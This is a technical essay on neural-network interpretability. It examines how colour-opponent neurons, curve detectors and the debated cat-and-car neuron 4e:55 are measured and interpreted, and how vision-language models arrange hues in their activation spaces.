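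The method comes from physiology. In the 1960s, Russell De Valois and colleagues showed monkeys lights of single wavelengths and recorded from cells on the pathway from the eye to the cortex. Some cells fired faster than their resting rate for certain wavelengths and slower for others. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2019) adapted the test to artificial neurons, and *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) extended it.

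A neuron's tuning curve plots its output against hue, using images filled with a single colour, one for each whole degree of hue. The colours are defined in HSL, which expresses RGB values as hue, saturation and lightness, and only the hue varies. The baseline is the neuron's output for a black image. A hue excites the neuron if it raises the output above the baseline, and inhibits it if it lowers the output below. A neuron is colour-opponent if some hues excite it and others inhibit it, non-opponent if hues only excite it or only inhibit it, and unresponsive if no hue changes its output from the baseline.

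A second test uses greyscale gratings, which are stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The researchers vary the stripes' angle, spacing and position. A neuron is spatially opponent if some gratings excite it and others inhibit it. Harris and colleagues call a neuron double opponent if it passes both tests.

Physiologists use that term more narrowly. In a single-opponent cell described on a Hanover College teaching page, red in the centre of the receptive field excites the cell and green in the surround inhibits it. In a double-opponent cell, one colour excites the cell in the centre and the other inhibits it, and these effects are reversed in the surround. This helps the cell detect the edge between red berries and green leaves.

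Uniform colours and grey stripes do not separate these two cells well. Suppose the single-opponent cell computes red in the centre minus green in the surround. The double-opponent cell computes red minus green in the centre, then subtracts the same difference in the surround. With a baseline of 0, their responses are:

| Stimulus | Single-opponent cell | Double-opponent cell |
|---|---|---|
| Red everywhere | 1 | 0 |
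| Green everywhere | -1 | 0 |
| White centre, black surround | 1 | 0 |
| Black centre, white surround | -1 | 0 |
| Red centre, green surround | 0 | 2 |

Only the first four stimuli resemble the ones in the tests. Based on those four, the single-opponent cell is classified as double opponent and the double-opponent cell as unresponsive. Real neurons are seldom so perfectly balanced, and Harris and colleagues allow no tolerance around the baseline, so a slight imbalance could change how a cell is classified. In their results, "double opponent" means only that a cell is opponent for both hue and grey patterns.

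### Neurons that respond to two opposite hues

Ivet Rafegas, Maria Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, used photographs instead of uniform colours to study VGG-M, a convolutional network trained to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For each neuron, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that excited it most, giving more weight to those with stronger responses. They scored the neuron as colour-selective if the colours of the averaged patch varied mainly away from the grey axis.

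About 40% of the neurons in the first convolutional layer were colour-selective, 30% in the second, and around 20% in deeper layers. The network relied on colour, since turning the test photographs grey raised its error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%. In *Color Representation in CNNs*, a related analysis, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) found opponent colour spaces at the earliest stage. Beyond the first layer, they found neurons that each responded to a single hue, with the preferred hues spread widely round the hue circle. Deeper still, they found neurons that combined colour with the shapes of objects and their parts.

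In 2018 Rafegas and Vanrell reported neurons that responded most strongly to two groups of image patches with roughly opposite hues. Harris and colleagues describe the typical pairs as red with cyan, blue with yellow, and magenta with green. These are complementary colours in RGB, where red is full red with no green or blue, and cyan is full green and blue with no red. Only blue with yellow is also one of Hering's pairs.

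Rafegas and Vanrell proposed calling these neurons double opponent. Harris and colleagues object that opponency requires knowing what inhibits a neuron as well as what excites it. Let h be the angle from red on the hue circle, and compare a neuron that outputs cos h with one that outputs cos 2h. The first gives 1 for red and -1 for cyan, so the next layer can distinguish them. The second gives 1 for both and -1 for the two hues halfway between them, so its output can show that a colour lies on the red-cyan axis but not at which end. Waves of this doubled frequency also appear in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, so a network could have such neurons simply because it learned which hues occur together.

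Collecting the patches that excite a neuron most also cannot show that it is an opponent neuron in the strict sense. The top patches for a neuron that outputs cos h would all be reddish, never cyan, so it would look like a neuron tuned to a single hue. A neuron with two hues in its top patches might be responding to the border between them, which also has to be ruled out.

In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) recoloured separate segments of the image patches that most excited neurons in three older convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Double-opponent neurons gradually replaced single-opponent ones in deeper layers, and in late layers the preferred hues lay mainly along an axis from blue to orange.

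### Squeezing colour through a bottleneck

Harris and colleagues studied what makes opponent neurons appear, using a network that Jack Lindsey and colleagues had designed to imitate the route from eye to brain. Two convolutional layers represent the retina and up to four more represent the visual cortex, followed by fully connected layers that assign the image to one of ten object categories. The second retinal layer is a bottleneck with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons, counting each filter as one neuron. Every other convolutional layer has 32. The researchers trained ten networks on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 for each combination of bottleneck width and number of cortical layers, or 300 networks in all.

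Narrower bottlenecks had a higher proportion of colour-opponent neurons, approaching 100% at a width of one. Most were also spatially opponent. In one network with four bottleneck neurons, three were opponent for both hue and gratings, while the fourth was non-opponent and responded most to blue. In the next layer, by contrast, a tighter bottleneck led to fewer opponent neurons and more that responded to colour without crossing the baseline. Opponency returned in the layer after that. Harris and colleagues suggest that the middle layer passes on the opponent code while its neurons become tuned to more specific hues.

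A layer with a width of one has a single neuron, so the percentage at each depth comes from only ten neurons, one per network. The trend across widths is better evidence than these percentages.

Opponency also depended on depth. It tended to peak in the second-to-last convolutional layer and fall in the last, however many layers the network had. In the 2019 experiments, each added layer moved this pattern one layer later, which Harris and colleagues took to mean that distance from the output matters more than distance from the input. The bottleneck is therefore not the only cause of the pattern.

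Harris and colleagues suggest that a narrow layer favours opponency because it forces the network to find an efficient colour code. Red, green and blue values carry largely the same information, as cone responses do, so a difference between them adds more information than another measure of brightness. A signed neuron is also efficient because it represents both directions of the difference.

A neuron's bias can determine whether it counts as opponent, even when the colours it compares stay the same. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(R - G + b), where R and G are the red and green values and b is the bias. If b is 0.5, the output is 0.5 for black, 1.5 for pure red and 0 for pure green, so the neuron is opponent. If b is 0, the outputs are 0, 1 and 0, and the neuron counts as non-opponent because its output cannot fall below zero. A wide layer has room for a second neuron that computes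 ReLU(G - R), so it can represent both directions of the difference with two non-opponent neurons. Some of the extra opponency in narrow layers could therefore come from networks merging two such neurons into one opponent neuron, without changing which colours they compare.

### Which colours the neurons oppose

Harris and colleagues described the most common opposition in their first report as red against green and noted its resemblance to biological vision. In a second analysis, they sorted neurons by the hue that inhibited them most, then looked at which hue excited them. The main axis ran from green to magenta. Magenta is full red and blue with no green, so this axis sets the green input channel against the other two. Most opponent neurons in narrow networks compared input channels in this way, rather than particular hues.

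Networks with wide bottlenecks and few layers learned a more complicated code. Some of their neurons responded most to orange-red or cyan-blue, hues that are not at the extremes of the RGB scheme. The researchers also measured how quickly the bottleneck layer's total output changed with hue. In narrow, deep networks, this rate followed nearly straight lines between the RGB extremes, but in wide, shallow ones it curved sharply.

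In a further experiment, the researchers rotated every hue in the training images by 90 degrees and trained new networks. The main peaks moved to the RGB extremes nearest their rotated positions, while the orange-red peak moved by exactly 90 degrees, to green. The main opponent axes therefore depend heavily on the input format, while the orange-red tuning follows the colours in the photographs. Neurons in untrained networks also responded most and least to extreme RGB values, although none was opponent, which supports this interpretation.

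Other controls show that the colours must also be useful for the task:

| Change to training | Effect on colour opponency |
|---|---|
| CIELAB values in place of RGB | Nearly the same pattern across layers |
| Colour channels shuffled at random for each image | Almost all of it disappeared, while spatial opponency remained |
| Photographs of house numbers | Much less, with only a slight rise in narrow bottlenecks |
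| Images cut into squares and rearranged | Lower, as was spatial opponency |

Shuffling the colour channels keeps the same pixel values in each image but stops any colour from reliably indicating a category. House numbers can be read without colour. The bottleneck remained in both cases, so pressure to compress is not enough by itself to produce colour opponency.

The results hold only partly for larger images. On ImageNet, opponency again rose in the narrowest bottlenecks, but it fell quickly as they widened, and these small networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy. On a six-category scene dataset, where accuracy reached 80%, the bottleneck layer behaved much as it had on CIFAR-10. The two layers after it had nearly equal shares of opponent neurons, except at a width of one. The rise in opponency in the bottleneck therefore generalises better than the drop just after it.

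Harris (2022), in *Human Processes in Artificial Vision*, later added bottlenecks to residual networks, a deeper and more capable design. The bottlenecks could increase the number of opponent neurons, but having more of these neurons did not consistently protect the networks against images altered to fool them.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks* (Bianco, 2025) measured colour tuning in the final features of several vision transformers (ViT), DINOv2 (a family of transformers trained without labels) and ResNet-18 (a convolutional network). The images were handwritten digits in ten evenly spaced hues. For each neuron, Bianco replaced the 1,000 images that produced the highest outputs with grey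 versions. The neuron counted as colour-selective if its summed output over these images fell below a quarter of its original value.

| Network | Colour-selective neurons | Of these, selective for two hue ranges |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7 of 512 | 0 |
| ViT-B | 119 of 768 | 32 |
| ViT-L | 207 of 1,024 | 107 |
| ViT-H | 478 of 1,280 | 280 |
| DINOv2-S | 34 of 384 | 5 |
| DINOv2-g | 138 of 1,536 | 42 |

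The peaks of the two ranges were on average more than 135 degrees apart in every model except DINOv2-S, and Bianco describes this as a high degree of colour opponency. But the widths of the ranges explain much of the distance. One range was about 45 degrees wide on average and the other about 135. If each peak sits in the middle of its range, the peaks must be at least 90 degrees apart for the ranges not to overlap. If the ranges were placed at random without overlapping, the distances between peaks would be spread evenly between 90 and 180 degrees, with an average of 135. The right baseline for the measured average is therefore 135 degrees, rather than the 90 degrees expected for two random points on a circle.

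The objection to Rafegas and Vanrell's neurons also applies here. Bianco looked only at the highest outputs, although many transformer features can be negative, so the test shows that two hues excite a neuron but not what inhibits it. The share of two-range neurons grew with model size in both transformer families. If these neurons were truly opponent, that growth would fit poorly with the idea that opponency comes from a shortage of neurons.

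CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) examined a version with a convolutional image encoder and found slightly fewer colour-selective neurons than is usual in object classifiers. In its shallower layers, they also found neurons that responded to one colour as a background, as the colour of printed letters, and as a written word. Such a neuron groups very different images under a single colour, such as red, without contrasting red with anything else.

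### What a tuning curve depends on

The choice of baseline can decide whether a neuron counts as opponent. For example, a neuron that outputs R + 0.2G + 0.2B, with each channel between 0 and 1, gives 0 for black, 1 for pure red, and 0.2 for pure green or pure blue. Against a black baseline, every hue excites the neuron, so it is non-opponent. Against a mid-grey baseline, which gives 0.7, red excites it while green and blue inhibit it, so it is opponent. Black is a natural zero for a computer, but it differs from the test colours in lightness as well as hue.

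The set of colours also affects the result. Mehrani, Mouraviev and Tsotsos (2020), in *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells*, note that evenly spaced HSL hues are unevenly spaced, and rotated, in a colour space based on the eye's cones, so the number of neurons counted for each hue depends on the space used. Harris and colleagues also divided the hue circle unequally, giving red, green and blue 90 degrees each and yellow, cyan and magenta 30 each. Neurons would therefore seem to favour red, green and blue even if their peak responses were spread randomly around the circle.

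The mix of colours in test photographs can influence which colours a neuron appears to prefer. Arias and colleagues found a correlation of 0.965 between the hues that CLIP's neurons preferred and the hues in ImageNet, and concluded that training on captions had preserved the distribution. But they had chosen the patches that most activated each neuron from ImageNet itself, so common hues had more chances to appear among them.

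Even a neuron that passes every test for colour opponency does not determine how its layer arranges colours. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that outputs 1 for red and -1 for green, and another that outputs 3 for both. The layer's vectors are then (1, 3) for red and (-1, 3) for green. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so the layer represents the two colours similarly even though the first neuron responds to them in opposite ways.

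## Single neurons that respond to curves, points and round shapes

Unlike most properties of shape, the orientation of a curve forms a closed loop, as hue does. An arc can bulge upwards, to the right, downwards or to the left, and a full turn brings it back to where it started. Researchers can therefore measure a neuron's response to curves in much the same way as its response to hues. They have studied neurons that respond to curves most closely in InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network from Google trained on ImageNet photographs.

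### A family of curve detectors

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one of them, its response gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. Two curves at nearly the same orientation therefore excite some of the same neurons and produce similar activation vectors.

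Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten of these neurons in detail. Using artificial curves, they found that the neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and that colour and brightness make little difference. The ten neurons do not cover every orientation. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two orientations, help to fill the gaps, and Gorton (2024) later used a sparse autoencoder to find more curve detectors for the missing orientations.

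InceptionV1 uses ReLU, but the weighted sum fed into ReLU can be far below zero. For the curve detector 3b:379, this sum averaged about -200 across the dataset and was positive in only 11% of cases. The researchers sampled images at different values of the sum, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand to check the pattern.

| Value before ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves at the preferred orientation |
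| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat or slightly off orientation |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images with no arcs, some curves about 45° off |
| Most strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

This looks much like an opponent code, with one kind of curve at the positive end, another at the negative end, and straight lines in between. But the negative end includes any curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred one, not only the curve that faces the opposite way.

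### Likeness and opposition in the same weights

The weights between layers explain both patterns. Each curve detector in this layer adds up the weighted outputs of simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Olah and colleagues found positive (excitatory) weights from earlier neurons with a similar orientation and negative (inhibitory) weights from those with an opposing one. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues compared four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. All four had the same pattern of weights, rotated to match each neuron's orientation. The researchers picked these four for their clean weights, so the other curve detectors' weights are presumably messier.

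Curves that face opposite ways are partly alike, which may be why the network has to separate them. The top of an arch and the bottom of a bowl are both nearly horizontal, so a neuron that detects short horizontal edges responds to both. In the two layers before 3b, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues found curve detectors that also responded weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and they call these responses echoes. The detectors in 3b have no echoes, plausibly because the negative weights cancel them.

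A simplified circuit shows how this could work. Suppose an early layer has one detector for arches and one for bowls, and each outputs 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the other. In the next layer, the arch detector subtracts the early bowl output from the early arch output, and the bowl detector does the reverse. The vectors below list the arch detector first.

| Where the vectors come from | Arch | Bowl | Cosine similarity |
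|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (1, 0.3) | (0.3, 1) | 0.55 |
| Next layer, before ReLU | (0.7, -0.7) | (-0.7, 0.7) | -1 |
| Next layer, after ReLU | (0.7, 0) | (0, 0.7) | 0 |

Arches and bowls can look similar, opposite or unrelated, depending on where in this circuit you measure. They look opposite only in the sums before ReLU, and the next layer does not receive those sums.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve neurons by hand to check their account of the learned weights. The hand-built neurons responded to artificial curves much as the learned ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. So the algorithm they read from the weights is enough to produce a curve detector.

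For these neurons, the opposite of a curve is a curve in a different orientation, not a pointed shape. *Curve Detectors* tested a series of shapes that changed step by step from sharp angles to smooth arcs. The strongest response rose at each step, but even a sharp angle excited the neurons if one of its sides lined up with part of the preferred curve. A corner at the right orientation therefore produces a weak positive response, while a perfectly smooth arc at the wrong orientation produces a strong negative one.

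### Inhibition from similar features

Inhibition can come from similar features as well as opposite ones. Olah and colleagues also examined InceptionV1 neurons that respond to one hue in the centre of their field with the opposing hue around it. A neuron in one layer excites the neuron for the same hue in the next. In early layers, neurons for very different hues inhibit it, but in later layers the inhibition comes mainly from slightly different hues, and the weights from very different hues are close to zero. The later neurons therefore have an inhibitory surround in the space of hues, made up of the hues on either side of their own.

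This kind of surround can remove similarity from a layer. Suppose six neurons prefer hues 60 degrees apart, and each outputs 1 for its own hue, 0.5 for the two neighbouring hues and 0 for the rest. The vectors for red and yellow have a cosine similarity of 0.67. In the next layer, each neuron subtracts half of each neighbouring hue's output from its own hue's output. For a red patch, the red neuron gets 1 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.5. The yellow neuron gets 0.5 - 0.5 = 0, and ReLU turns any negative sums into zeros. Each hue now activates only its own neuron, so the cosine similarity between red and yellow is 0.

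In this example, each hue inhibits only neighbouring hues, so the weights depend on similarity, but the next layer no longer represents that similarity. The inhibition probably has more to do with ruling out alternatives. Red and orange are easy to confuse and a patch cannot be both, so it helps to suppress one of them. Red and green rarely need to inhibit each other in later layers because earlier layers have already distinguished them. Olah and colleagues chose neurons with simple connections here too, but note that neurons tuned to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, have more complicated weights.

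Features can also inhibit each other in one layer and activate the same neurons in the next. *Zoom In* traces how InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. Over three layers, the neurons for heads facing left and those for heads facing right form two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. Both pathways then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The network therefore both contrasts the two poses and groups them, but the negative weights show only the contrast.

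### The cat-and-car neuron

A neuron deeper in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues adjusted an image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. This produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they concluded that these had no subtle feature in common. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic, and 4e:55 became the standard example.

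*Zoom In* offered superposition as the explanation, which Elhage and colleagues later studied in toy models. Its main example was a car feature that seemed to spread across neurons for dogs. Later layers could recover the car feature as long as cars and dogs did not appear together.

Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, rejected this explanation on 15 October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its best-known examples. In a passage from the essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes how he went back to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds looking for one thing they shared, and saw that 4e:55 was a V-shape neuron.

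Cats' faces taper to the chin, and a car seen at an angle comes to a point at the front. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* also lists fox faces and V-shaped flames. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

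The revision narrows the disagreement to whether anything connects cats and cars, which excite the neuron on both readings. Pool tables and flames are good evidence for a connection, because neither has cat or car parts such as whiskers or headlights. Furry legs fit less well, though two legs that meet at the top do make an upside-down V.

The shared feature is unclear. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes it as pointedness and reports that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The shell is round, but a dobermann's face is long and narrow, so a simple scale from pointed to round does not obviously explain why the face fails to excite the neuron. A V is also more specific than a point, since an upside-down V is just as pointed but is no longer a V.

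People may also see the pattern because they are looking for it. Photographs contain many corners and tapering outlines, so a person who searches any grid of images for a V will probably find several. A fair check would mix the neuron's top images with random ones and ask people who don't know which are which to mark every V.

The monkey brain offers a possible parallel. *Faces, Bodies, Spiders, and Radios* (2020) describes how Pinglei Bao, in Doris Tsao's laboratory at Caltech, showed monkeys images of thousands of objects while he recorded from a little-understood part of the visual cortex. The cells responded strongly to spiders, helicopters and chairs, which seem to share only thin protrusions, and showed almost no activity for smooth, round objects such as faces. This makes a neuron for pointed things more plausible, but it does not show that round shapes are the negative end of a scale,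 because almost no activity is different from inhibition.

### How a neuron's meaning spreads

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step links similar things, but the first and last have no obvious similarity, much as small changes in hue lead from red to green.

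Under superposition, a network short of neurons should combine things that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related, whereas under recursive generalization it should combine similar things into coarser categories. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. Single neurons in the small versions covered many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none when researchers first studied the original network. Superposition would also require a later neuron to recover the car feature from the dog neurons, but he reports that none does.

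The experiment with different sizes is more persuasive than the rereading of 4e:55, because it compares what the two theories predict as space runs out. It supports grouping by likeness within a neuron, but that theory needs some limit on what counts as alike. Cammarata suggests that several meanings share a neuron because they are similar from the network's point of view. If the only evidence for that similarity is that they share a neuron, no neuron could count against the theory.

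Some of his examples avoid this problem. One neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to seemingly random characters in web addresses. When he decoded those characters, they turned out to be words containing "pr", a result that doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the neuron. Other cases leave more room for interpretation. Goodfire's researchers describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. Colorado has tornadoes, and "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", so it is easy to find a similarity but hard to know whether it explains the response.

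### Whether a neuron's two sides are opposites

Cammarata often counts neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's response, as separate units. In InceptionV1, only the positive pole reaches the next layer. If round shapes push 4e:55 below zero, ReLU makes its output zero, the same as for an image with no relevant features. Later layers therefore cannot use this neuron alone to identify a round shape. Training also does little to control whether an image gives -10 or -200, since the output is zero either way, so the images with the lowest values may simply contain many inhibiting features.

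Many newer language models use gated neurons, whose positive and negative outputs can both matter. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input. One sum passes through a gate, a function that stays near zero when the sum is negative and grows when it is positive. The neuron multiplies the result by the other sum, which can be positive or negative, and adds the product times a fixed vector w to the model's activations. The sign of the product determines whether the activations move in the direction of w or in the opposite direction.

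The two poles of a gated neuron always push the activations in opposite directions, w and -w, but the inputs that trigger them need not be opposites. One pole might respond to pointed shapes and the other to round ones, or one to pointed shapes and the other to grass. In some neurons, one pole is hardly used. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose gate opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice it only adds -w.

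Neuroscientists have also begun to study both the strongest and the weakest responses of single neurons. Gondur, Stan and colleagues found visual neurons with two-tailed responses, where one distinct group of images produces the highest responses and another produces the lowest. This differs from the usual view that a visual neuron has one preferred feature, so a few images excite it strongly and the rest have little effect. The finding suggests that low responses can carry information too. To show that the low end is the opposite of the high end, an experimenter would also need intermediate images that produce intermediate responses.

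In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures don't show whether a neuron's two poles are related to each other, because he counts each pole separately. A neuron with two clear but unrelated poles counts as two successes. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have two clear poles (0.9 × 0.9), and every one of those neurons could still combine two unrelated things.

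### Objections and later evidence

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a significant update. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that researchers can be sure they have the complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could mean something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

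In his essay, Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions. He writes that the percentages depend on how weak a response one counts and on what one treats as a single thing, and that why things share a neuron matters more than the score. The gain over earlier work is also smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. In 2023 his team at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, but Mowshowitz points out that this is not comparable with the 90% for Qwen3-32B. Cammarata now puts the share of GPT-2 XL neurons with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500.

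Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that language-model neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. They tested their descriptions in several ways, including using them to simulate a neuron's responses, and compared neurons with random directions in activation space. Such tests partly answer Nanda's objection, because a description that is too loose should predict badly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

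Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The Llama neuron that only adds -w responds to questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

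Besides similarity and contrast, inputs can share a neuron because they call for the same output. A vision neuron could group cats and cars for this reason if a later computation needed the same signal for both. Researchers could trace where the output of 4e:55 goes to find out. Connections to later neurons for pointed outlines in general would support the V-shape reading, while connections only to neurons for cats and neurons for cars would support the 2020 reading. The 1% figure also does not show whether a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions.

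### Testing for a pointed-round axis

The photographs that excite or inhibit 4e:55 differ in many ways besides how pointed they are. A better test would use artificial shapes that change in one respect at a time, as the series from angles to arcs did for the curve detectors. An experimenter could start with a square and soften its corners little by little until it became a circle, then do the same with triangles and stars. The possible readings of the neuron predict different responses:

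| Stimulus | Neuron for V shapes | Pointed-round axis | Unrelated cat and car features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain V | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Upside-down V | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Star, corners gradually softened | Falls if a corner forms a V | Falls steadily | Little change |
| Circle | Zero or below | Clearly negative | Near zero |
| Cat's face redrawn with a round outline | Weak | Weak or negative | Strong |

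These values are for the sum before ReLU, measured against a neutral image. The choice of that image matters, as it does for colour neurons. A blank field has no outline, so a circle might lower the response only because closed shapes in general inhibit the neuron. Straight lines, and shapes that are neither very pointed nor very round, would be better neutral images.

Rounding a shape's corners also reduces its area. A square with sides of 100 pixels covers 10,000 pixels, while the largest circle that fits inside it covers about 7,854. A neuron that responded more to large shapes would seem to respond more to pointed ones, so the experimenter would have to enlarge the rounder shapes to keep the area constant. Each step would also need many versions at slightly different positions and angles. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a curve could shift a neuron's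 response by several standard deviations, so a single drawing could make a smooth trend look like a jump.

If the activation of 4e:55 fell steadily as shapes went from pointed to round, across many kinds of shape and at every orientation, that would show that the neuron responds to pointedness. To use pointedness as an axis with two ends, the network would also need a way to represent roundness after ReLU, such as a second neuron that responds more strongly as corners soften.

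## Distances between colours across a whole layer

The distance between two colours in a layer depends on all of the layer's neurons, so researchers also compare whole activation vectors. They mostly use linear probes, class averages and representational similarity analysis, and each of these methods can create a contrast between colours or hide one.

### Probes, averages and similarity tables

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of a frozen network, meaning one whose own weights no longer change. For an activation vector a, a probe for red computes

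score = w · a + b

and answers "red" when the score is positive. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the answers match the labels. If the probe then works on new images, the layer holds information about red that a weighted sum can extract. Some researchers also use w as the concept vector for red.

The direction of w depends on which colours the probe has to distinguish from red. For example, a layer with two neurons might output (3, 1) for red and (3, 0) for orange. These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The first neuron doesn't help a probe separate the two colours, so the probe's weights for red point along (0, 1) and its weights for orange along (0, -1). The probe directions are opposite, even though the layer's outputs for the two colours point in nearly the same direction.

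A class average, or centroid, is the mean of the activation vectors for examples of one colour. It doesn't depend on the other colours, but it includes whatever the examples have in common, such as a white background. Researchers often subtract an overall mean to remove this shared part, but this has side effects.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare two systems that have no neurons in common, such as two networks, or a network and a person. For each system, researchers fill in a table with the similarity of every pair of colours, so 100 colours give 4,950 entries. They then correlate the two tables. Adding the same constant to every entry in one table leaves the correlation unchanged, so a table whose lowest cosine is 0.3 can give the same result as one whose lowest is -0.6. RSA can show that a network arranges colours much as people do, but not that it stores any of them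 as opposites.

If a network's output changes only gradually as its input changes, it will give nearly identical colours nearly identical vectors, whatever it has learned. Finding crimson close to scarlet is therefore weak evidence about the effects of training. Distances between very different hues, and uneven spacing between colours, are more informative.

*Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (2022) describes networks that learned to classify Munsell colours under lights of different colours. The training goal treated every Munsell colour as an entirely distinct class. The only relation it set between colours was that each excluded the others, so it gave the networks no reason to group similar colours. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) nonetheless showed similarities that closely resembled the layout of the Munsell atlas. Part of that layout was presumably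 already in the pixel values, but training did not remove it.

### One hundred hues in three vision-language models

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of hue. The researchers studied three vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. A vision-language model joins a vision network to a language model so that it can answer questions about images. The vision network produces a vector for every patch of the image, and a projection layer converts these vectors into a form the language model can process. The researchers measured colour in the converted vectors, which have between 3,584 and 4,096 entries, before they entered the language model's own layers.

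They made 100 images, each showing one coloured square in the centre of a white background. The hues were evenly spaced around the HSV colour wheel, which, like HSL, calculates hue from RGB values. For each hue h, they averaged the vectors of the relevant patches to get a centroid μ(h), subtracted the overall mean μ, and scaled the result to length 1:

v(h) = (μ(h) - μ) / |μ(h) - μ|.

The cosine similarity between two hues a distance Δ apart is then

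g(Δ) = v(h) · v(h + Δ).

Each starting hue has its own curve, and averaging the curves gives an overall profile of similarity against hue difference.

The hues formed a closed loop. Similarity between two hues fell steadily until they were about 90 degrees apart, reached a minimum beyond that, and then rose again. The loop was uneven, with the greens bunched together. The models' similarity tables correlated at 0.93 for Qwen and InternVL, 0.94 for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.98 for InternVL and Gemma.

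Each hue appeared in only one image, so these centroids describe coloured squares rather than colour in general. Fully vivid yellow on the HSV wheel is also much lighter than fully vivid blue and stands out less against white, so some of the measured distances may reflect lightness or contrast rather than hue. Still, centroids from similar synthetic images affect the models' behaviour, since swapping one colour's vector for another's usually changed the colour they reported in a photograph.

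The distances also predicted how confident the models were. Savietto and colleagues showed them between 4 and 12 coloured squares and asked which was most like a target colour. They measured confidence by how far the chosen answer's score was above the average score of the others. They also calculated how much closer the chosen colour was to the target than the alternatives were. This difference had a correlation with confidence of 0.78 to 0.84 when they calculated it from the cosines, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 when they used distance on the HSV wheel. But HSV is a weak baseline because equal steps on it do not look equal to people, so CIELAB distance would have been a harder test.

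### Opposite hues and the rise in the tail

In the average profile, similarity is lowest before 180 degrees, so these models represent hues half a turn apart on the HSV wheel as more alike than some hues that are closer together. If they stored opposite hues as opposites, similarity should be lowest at 180 degrees. The result counts against both the plain circular code and two signed axes spaced evenly around the wheel, since in both, similarity falls to -1 at 180 degrees.

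Karkada and colleagues' theory, which builds a loop of hues from pairs of waves, already allows for such a rise. If the second pair carries half as much variance as the first, then

g(Δ) = (cos Δ + 0.5 cos 2Δ) / 1.5.

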